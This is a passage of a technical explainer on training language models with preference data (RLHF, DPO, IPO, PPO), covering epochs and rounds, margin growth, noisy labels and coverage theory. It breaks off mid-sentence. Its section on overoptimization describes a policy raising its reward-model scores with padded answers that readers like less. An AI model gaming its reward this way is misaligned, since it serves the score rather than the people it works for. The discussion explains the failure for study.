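# Training language models on preference data over many epochs and rounds

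## The training loop and the terms it uses

In preference training, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which response is better, and adjust the model to favor the better kind. This usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example responses. Comparisons are practical because people can often judge two answers more easily than they can write a good one. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

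Training on preference data nearly always involves repetition. A run can pass over the same pairs several times. It can also pause while the updated model generates new responses and an annotator judges them, then continue on the new pairs. Papers often call both procedures "iterations," although the two can change a model in different ways.

### One pair through the loop

The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, gives a simple example. The prompt is "What color is the sky?" and the two responses are "It is blue." and "It is green." An annotator picks the first. The prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ ($w$ for winner) and the rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for loser) together form a preference pair. The dataset of these triples is $\mathcal{D}$.

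The annotator may be a person or another language model with written instructions for judging. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language models now label most of the popular datasets for training directly on pairs. The mechanics are the same with either kind of annotator, but the labels reflect the annotator's habits.

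The model under training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A policy assigns a probability to every possible response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a whole response as a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

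Here $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Programs work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The training program next computes a preference loss, a number that falls as the chosen response ranks further above the rejected one. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter, and it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

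$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. In practice, optimizers refine this rule and average over a batch of pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used 64 pairs per update by default and a learning rate of one millionth, which is still Hugging Face's default. The program then repeats the update with the next batch.

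### From choices to a loss

Turning a choice into a loss takes an assumption about how annotators choose. They are not consistent: the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, therefore treats each choice as a weighted coin flip. Every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

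$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x, y_w)}{\exp r(x, y_w) + \exp r(x, y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats," and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "blue" has a score of 1.5 and "green" has a score of 0.5, the annotator picks "blue" with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

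Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model $r_\phi$, which has its own parameters $\phi$. It is commonly a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is the negative log probability that it assigns to the annotators' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ -\log \sigma(d_\phi) \big], \qquad d_\phi = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)$$

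Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, and $d_\phi$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. A reward model that scores the two sky answers equally has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss falls to 0.05 if the model scores "blue" 3 points higher than "green", and rises to 3.05 if it scores "green" 3 points higher.

### Two routes from pairs to policy

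The older route trains a reward model first and then sets the pairs aside. The policy writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Unchecked, this would drive the policy toward whatever text the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that usually dates from the start of preference training:

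$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The notation $y \sim \pi$ means that the responses are sampled from the policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty on this divergence, and higher values keep the policy closer to the reference model.

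Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and used the fact that it has an exact solution. For each prompt the objective equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

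$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gets around that:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

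The first term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy takes the place of the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ -\log \sigma(m_\theta) \big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta \, \big[ \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l) \big]$$

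Here $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the log probability of a response $y$ under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. The margin $m_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between $\Delta_\theta$ for the chosen response and $\Delta_\theta$ for the rejected one.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, a common default. At the first step, the policy and reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Some updates later, the log probability of "It is blue." has risen by 0.5 and that of "It is green." has fallen by 2.5. The margin is now 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The margin and loss would be the same if the first log probability had fallen by 1 and the second by 4. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the probability of the chosen response also falls, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

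The gradient of the DPO loss shows what each pair contributes to an update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sigma(-m_\theta) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \right]$$

The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is one half at the start of training and larger for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so even pairs with a large margin keep contributing to the gradient over long training.

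Both routes need generated responses. They differ in when the generation happens:

```
ROUTE 1: reward model, then reinforcement learning

generate responses; annotator labels pairs        <-- GENERATION
train the reward model on the pairs
policy = SFT model; reference = frozen copy
for each batch of prompts:
    generate responses with the current policy    <-- GENERATION
    score them: reward minus KL penalty
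    repeat K times over this batch:
        for each minibatch:
            update the policy

ROUTE 2: DPO on a fixed set of pairs

generate responses; annotator labels pairs        <-- GENERATION
policy = SFT model; reference = frozen copy
for each epoch:
    for each batch of pairs:
        compute the DPO loss
        update the policy
```

The inner part of Route 1 follows the order of the pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) and takes a lot of compute. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for speeding up this kind of training, counts six operations on four models in every cycle. The policy generates responses, the reward model, the reference model and a critic (a model that predicts how much reward is still to come) each process them, and then the policy and the critic are both trained. In Route 2, the policy generates nothing once training has begun.

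### Four things called an iteration

| Term | What happens once | New responses? | New labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update step | The parameters change, using one batch or minibatch | No | No |
| PPO pass | Training goes once through a batch of freshly generated responses | No | No |
| Epoch | Training goes once through a fixed set of pairs | No | No |
| Round | The current model generates, a judge labels, and training runs on the result | Yes | Yes |

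The number of update steps in an epoch is the number of pairs divided by the batch size. With 64,000 pairs in batches of 64, an epoch takes 1,000 update steps, and Hugging Face's default of three epochs takes 3,000. Steps are easy to miscount when a program uses gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several minibatches before changing the parameters. All the minibatches in that sum count as one update step.

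PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common choice of algorithm for the reinforcement learning in Route 1. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get more out of each sample. Standard methods of its type made one gradient update per sample. PPO draws a batch with the current policy, records the probabilities at that moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and makes $K$ passes over the batch before it draws another. Repeated passes can push the policy too far on the strength of a few samples, so PPO limits the reward for moving. For each token it maximizes

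$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.10 adds nothing more to the objective once its probability passes 0.12. PPO anchors the policy to both $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with every new batch, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which normally stays fixed for the whole run.

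Schulman and colleagues called the $K$ passes "epochs," but the word has since been used in other senses too. The settings in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) include a million generated responses, or "~8.56 epochs," which means 8.56 passes over the *prompts*. The same list gives four PPO updates "per epoch," which here means per batch of 512 responses. The run therefore makes about 7,800 update steps, and each response is used in at most four of them. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, likewise combines 10 passes over its prompts with 2 passes over each batch of responses. The meaning of $K$ also varies. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it for the number of outer cycles of data collection, while Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)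 follows the original usage, with $K$ set to 1, 2 or 4 in different experiments.

A round is the largest unit. Ouyang and colleagues described an optional round for InstructGPT in which more comparisons are collected on the current best policy and used to train a new reward model, and then a new policy. The term usually refers to this larger cycle, in which a whole new set of responses is labeled before training resumes, rather than to a PPO batch, although the policy also generates responses and a model scores them in each batch. Human labelers can add information in each round that the earlier labels lacked, while a fixed reward model can only apply what it has already learned to new text.

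Developers who train in rounds must also choose which model to measure change against. If they replace the reference model with the latest policy at each round, the KL divergence can stay small in every round while the model drifts far from where it started. The same can happen within a single run if the reference model changes during training. Hugging Face's trainer has an option for this, off by default, that blends the current policy into the reference at regular intervals.

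### On-policy and off-policy responses

Responses are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from an older version or another model. The distinction matters because a preference loss acts directly only on the responses in the data. If the model would almost never write either response in a pair, learning to rank them may do little to improve the responses it usually writes.

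Strictly speaking, data stops being on-policy after one update step. PPO's second pass over a batch already uses responses from a slightly older policy, and the ratio $\rho_t$ is there partly to correct for that. DPO has no such correction. In the original recipe, the pairs come from the reference model, so they are on-policy at the first step and less so at each later one. Many developers reuse public datasets of other models' responses, which are off-policy from the start. When the model that generated the data is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the data.

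In practice, developers use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert describes them applying the term to preference data in which some responses came from the model they were training and others came from a larger pool of models. A claim about on-policy data is hard to assess without knowing what share of the responses the policy generated and how many updates ago.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

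Training can go wrong in two ways that look similar. In both, the number that the training program optimizes keeps improving while the model gets worse at something. In *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, Lambert distinguishes the two by what has stopped improving.

A reward model overfits when what it learns from its training pairs fails to generalize to unseen pairs. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks "It is green." as the better answer. After one pass over the data, the mistake has little effect on the model. After many passes, the model may memorize the pair and rank it as labeled, while its accuracy on pairs outside the training set falls. Held-out pairs with correct labels will reveal the problem, because they test the same task on different data.

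Overoptimization can happen without memorization. Suppose annotators tend to prefer longer answers because they are often more complete, and the reward model learns this correctly. The policy then learns to write longer answers. Its scores rise on both old and new prompts, and for a while the answers do get better. Past some point the extra length is padding, and readers like the answers less even as the scores keep rising. Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal the decline if the same reward model does the scoring. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments of what the policy now writes. DPO has the same problem because its margin functions as a reward, and a policy can keep widening that margin after its responses have stopped improving.

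## What theory says about training a preference loss to convergence

Training has converged when further updates no longer change the model much. With the DPO loss and a fixed set of pairs, training may never converge. If each pair keeps the same label in every epoch and the model can rank them all as labeled, a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss. Conflicting labels or a different loss function can stop the margin from growing. Neither determines the probabilities the model gives to responses outside the data, so two models with the same loss can write very different responses.

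### Why the margin keeps growing

For one pair with margin $m$, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, which equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The reference model stays fixed, so the gradient of the margin involves only the policy. By the chain rule, multiplying it by this slope gives the DPO gradient shown earlier, with $\sigma(-m)$ as the pair's weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

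The table shows one pair as its margin $m$ grows, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-ratio difference, $h = m/\beta$, is how much log probability the chosen response has gained relative to the rejected one since the start of training.

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Log-ratio difference $h$ | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ |
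| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Long responses make the last figure easy to reach, even though it looks absurd. If both responses have 200 tokens, the log probability of each only has to change by an average of 0.125 per token.

The weight never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If each update raises the margin in proportion to the weight, as plain gradient descent roughly does for a single pair, reaching a margin of 5 takes about 18 times as many updates as reaching 2, and reaching 10 takes about 145 times as many as reaching 5. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale updates when gradients are small, can raise the margin faster.

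In practice something else ends the run. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) lumps together the noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of training into one threshold, here called $g$. Updates on a pair become negligible when the slope of the loss with respect to $h$, which is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ in size, drops below $g$. Solving for $h$ gives

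$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{g} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2g$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a threshold of $g = 0.001$, training stalls at a log-ratio difference of about 46. Lowering $g$ to 0.0001 raises this to 69. A flat loss curve may therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule more than the data. The formula is best treated as an upper bound, since the differences measured in the paper's experiments generally stayed below it.

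### What one label per pair hides

Annotators who disagree give the margin somewhere to stop. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefer response A to response B, and the data contain their labels in that proportion. If $m$ is now A's margin over B, the average loss on the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the minimum lies where $\sigma(m) = p$, or

$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

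Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general form of this result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The best margin is the log-odds of the labels, which is infinite when the label is certain.

If 70% of labels favor A, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the margin is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Raising the margin to 5 would increase the average loss to 1.51, far above the 0.69 of an untrained policy. So with enough labels on each pair, the training loss would penalize a margin that is too large.

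However, preference datasets often contain only one label per pair. The recorded share is then 100% or 0%, regardless of what most annotators would have chosen. Training on the pair for ten epochs repeats the same label ten times. For our 70–30 pair, the label has a 70% chance of favoring A and a 30% chance of favoring B, and in both cases the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the recorded direction. Adding a few labels often doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of annotators prefer one response and each pair has three labels, all three favor that response about half the time, so the recorded share is still 100%.

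A network can still learn something close to the true share from single labels, because it uses the same parameters for every pair. When many similar pairs have conflicting labels, their gradients oppose one another and limit the margins. This works only while the network treats the pairs alike. If more epochs let it distinguish them, each margin can follow its own label, even if that label is wrong.

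### Losses with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to how DPO values a preference. They describe a family of objectives in which the reward is $\Psi(p)$ for a response that annotators prefer with probability $p$ to a comparison response, minus the usual KL penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% then increases $\Psi$ as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. At 100%, $\Psi$ is infinite and no finite KL penalty can offset it, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability, however high $\beta$ is.

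Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which cannot exceed 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and annotators always prefer one of them, the best IPO policy generates the preferred response with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 for $\beta = 10$. The best DPO policy generates it with probability 1 in all three cases.

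The resulting loss on a pair is a squared error. In the scaling used here, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

so training pulls a margin of 0.9 back down as firmly as it pulls a margin of 0.1 up. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the loss in terms of the log-ratio difference, as $\big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, with $\tau$ in the role of $\beta$. The target is the same, $h = 5$ for a setting of 0.1, but the two losses differ by a factor of $\beta^2$. A learning rate that suits one version may be far too large or small for the other.

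Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use the first scaling, which makes it easy to compare IPO with DPO and with the hinge loss of a method called SLiC. Label smoothing is a fourth option. It keeps the DPO loss but treats every recorded label as wrong with some probability $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha) \log \sigma(m) - \alpha \log \sigma(-m)$$

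This has the same form as the loss for annotators who disagree, so it has a finite minimum even when the data contain one label per pair. The best margins follow from setting each slope to zero:

| Loss on a pair | Best margin if every label agrees | Best margin if 70% agree |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: $-\log \sigma(m)$ | None; larger is always better | 0.85 |
| DPO with 10% label smoothing | 2.20 | 0.66 |
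| IPO: $(m - \frac{1}{2})^2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hinge: $\max(0, 1 - m)$ | Anything from 1 up | 1 |

The hinge loss gives a pair no gradient once its margin passes 1, so updates on other pairs can push the margin higher. Its target is 1 whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Label smoothing assumes the same uncertainty for every pair, including those that all annotators would label alike, and developers have to guess $\alpha$. How tight each of these targets is depends on $\beta$, which developers can change. At $\beta = 0.01$, for example, the IPO target is a log-ratio difference of 50. With IPO and label smoothing, the margin settles at a value that depends on a setting rather than on when the run ends.

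Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the argument on policies with three possible responses and three parameters, using preferences they wrote themselves. In one dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 updates, the DPO policy always produced A at every regularization strength they tried, while the IPO policy stayed near the uniform reference policy when regularization was strong. They also found that DPO drives a response's probability toward zero if it never wins a comparison. Such responses must be common in real data, where most responses appear once. These policies share no parameters between responses, so the experiments isolate the effect of the loss function but don't show how a language model would behave.

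The same argument applies to a separate reward model, whose loss has the same logistic form. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model and leave it underfit. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty in the next stage still constrains the policy somewhat. DPO has no separate reward-model stage. Stopping training early can serve the same purpose, although choosing a checkpoint by validation loss may select the wrong one.

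A finite target for the margin does not guarantee a good ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the model toward a fixed gain over the reference model's log ratio. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log probability 8 higher than the chosen one, a gain of 5 leaves the rejected response ahead by 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes a deeper limitation of both DPO and IPO, which control the ratio between two responses but not how far either one moves from the reference model.

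### The response that nobody judged

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotators compare A with B and prefer A. No one ever judges C. Here are two policies that training might produce:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
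| Policy 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so both have a log-ratio difference of $\ln 9 = 2.2$, a margin of 0.22 and the same loss. Their IPO, hinge and smoothed losses are also equal, since those depend only on the margin. But Policy 1 usually writes the preferred response, while Policy 2 writes C nine times in ten and has made A much less likely than before. Any policy of the form $(9q,\, q,\, 1 - 10q)$ would fit the data equally well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar case in an appendix, in which infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss. They prove that the minimum is unique only if the comparisons can include every response the policy can write.

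Which of these policies a run reaches depends on how responses share the model's parameters. If each response had its own parameter, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's equally and leave C's unchanged. At the same ratio of nine to one, the result would be about (0.78, 0.09, 0.13), so C would lose a little probability. In a neural network, an update meant for A and B also changes C's score, and we can only find out where the probability goes by measuring it.

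The side effect can be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers three equally likely responses with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose annotators see only the last two and prefer (½, ½). Training then raises the first feature's weight and lowers the second's. If the weights change by +1 and −1, the probabilities go from one third each to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both of the compared responses lose probability to the one annotators never saw. If true quality is also a weighted sum of the features, that unseen response is the best of the three.

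### How much of the response space the data must cover

Song and colleagues turn the problem into a condition on coverage, which measures how likely the reference model was to produce the responses that a trained policy might favor. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ that training could return, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

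If the rewards implied by the DPO policy have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, and global coverage holds, then the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The proof uses three responses, only two of which the reference model can produce. A policy can imply almost perfectly accurate rewards for those two and still put its remaining probability on the third. The objective that DPO was meant to optimize penalizes KL divergence from the reference model, and for this policy that penalty is infinite. IPO provably fails in a similar way.

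Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. In the earlier example, that penalty would be four times as large for Policy 2 as for Policy 1. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, so the reference model has to cover only the policies within that distance. The guarantee still assumes the optimizer finds the best policy. It also weakens quickly as the allowed distance grows, since a modest KL divergence can permit an enormous probability ratio on a rare response. A reward model that badly overrates C can still lead the policy to C.

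Language models formally satisfy global coverage because they give every string of tokens some probability, but the constant is too large to be useful. For example, a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. If training could return a policy that always writes this response, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{30}$. The theorem shows that a low loss on the pairs is not enough to rule out failure, but it does not show that DPO must fail on such data.

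Song and colleagues propose adding to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on new, unlabeled responses. This discourages the policy from drifting toward C without requiring anyone to judge C. However, the model must generate text during training, which DPO was designed to avoid.

### Pessimistic methods

A pessimistic method discounts a response when there is little data about it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to do this. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best KL-regularized policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster as the policy raises the probability of responses that were rare under the reference model. This lowers the maximum factor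 to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the maximum is about 11 instead of 22,000.

$\chi$PO replaces the $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It also clips the resulting margin, which removes the incentive to widen it indefinitely. The added $z$ separates the two policies in the example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the $\chi$PO margin is 0.38 for Policy 1 and 0.24 for Policy 2, and the losses are 0.52 and 0.58. Policy 2 has the higher loss because it reached the right ratio by making both judged responses rare.

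Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen $\beta$ and high probability, the reward of the $\chi$PO policy falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi$ by at most an amount on the order of

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent, $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails and $V$ a limit on the implied reward differences. The coverage term $C^\pi$ is computed only for the policy being compared against. A policy that always writes A has $C^\pi = 1/0.4 = 2.5$, and the bound against it does not get worse even if other policies favor rare responses. The known bounds for DPO instead depend on the policy with the worst coverage.

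The proof assumes that responses are sampled from the reference model, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the ideal solution. Training on a public dataset of other models' responses violates the first assumption. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^\pi$, which developers don't know, and a default choice gives a weaker bound. Many developers add an SFT term to the DPO loss for a similar purpose. Huang and colleagues show that the SFT term protects against poor coverage only under a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

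*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the responses come from a known model. Its method, PEPO, splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then puts the policies on a common scale, using their average change on responses in the data, and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to each response. Suppose one member of the ensemble ends up at Policy 1 and another at Policy 2. After rescaling, they agree on A and B but differ widely on C, and taking the lower value for C gives exactly Policy 1. The method relies on this disagreement, so it would not help if every member had drifted toward C.

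PEPO's guarantee also depends on the coverage of a single policy, but it applies only in a tabular setting, where each prompt and response has its own entry and nothing learned about one carries over to another. The bound grows with the number of possible responses, and the required ensemble size grows with the logarithm of that number. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula requires more than 7,500 members. Barla and colleagues used two or three in their language-model experiments, so any success there is due more to the general idea than to the theorem. PEPO also produces an ensemble instead of a single trained model, which makes it awkward to use between rounds.

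### What the generalization results prove

The coverage results take accurate implied rewards as given. Other work asks how well a model trained on finite, noisy data ranks new pairs. Im and Li study labels that flip at random with probability $\epsilon$. In their theoretical setup, the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, with opposite correct answers, and each response is a single token. For large datasets and well-separated clusters, they show that the share of new pairs with the wrong ranking is at most

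$$c \, \exp\left(-\frac{d \gamma^2}{5(2 + \gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the dimension of the representations and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The noise rate does not appear in the bound. It has to stay below one half by a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Within each cluster the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones, and their combined pull sets the direction of training.

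This is encouraging for short runs on simple data. Im and Li assume few enough updates that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value, so the theorem does not cover a model that later memorizes individual flipped labels. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about an AI's behavior, after deliberately flipping some of the labels. Accuracy on held-out examples held up under more noise when the model's representations of the two classes were further apart. Open-ended responses are harder because they run to hundreds of tokens and because annotators' mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as favoring longer responses, that do not average out as random flips do.

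Wills and colleagues prove a broader bound that separates three sources of error: a network too small to represent the best scores, a limited sample, and a mismatch with the Bradley–Terry model. Neither more data nor a larger network can remove the mismatch. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Scores that fit both figures imply that 84% prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no set of scores can match all three figures, even though the annotators' ranking is consistent.

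The theorem applies to a model with limits on its scores, trained on independent samples. It excludes pairs on which all annotators would agree, because those have infinite log-odds. The length of training affects the bound only through the optimization error, the gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss, so more epochs can only improve the bound. More epochs could still harm the model without worsening the bound, because the sampling terms already allow for the worst model that could fit the data. Ordinary DPO has no limit on its scores, so these terms can grow with the margins.

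Even with these limits, the guarantee is loose at realistic dataset sizes. With 60,000 pairs, score margins of up to 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone allows the model's accuracy to be 33 percentage points below the best possible, even if every other source of error is zero. Reducing that gap to 5 points would take about 120 million pairs. Accuracy here means that the policy has raised the preferred response's probability *relative to* the other one's. Wills and colleagues note that both responses can lose probability while this measure improves.

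## Measurements of how response probabilities change during training

The DPO loss does not determine where probability goes as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows. To measure this, researchers pause training at intervals and track the log probabilities of the chosen response, the rejected response and various others. The chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO even as the margin improves. The two main causes appear to be lowering the probability of responses that were already unlikely under the model and training on pairs whose responses are too similar. How much harm this does depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

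### How one update reaches other responses

Training on one response changes the probabilities of many others, because they all depend on the same parameters. The study of these effects over a run is called learning dynamics. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one update into three factors. For a single predicted token, an update on training example $u$ changes the log probabilities on another example $o$ by approximately

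$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(o) \, \mathcal{K}(o, u) \, \mathcal{G}(u)$$

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the factors plain names:

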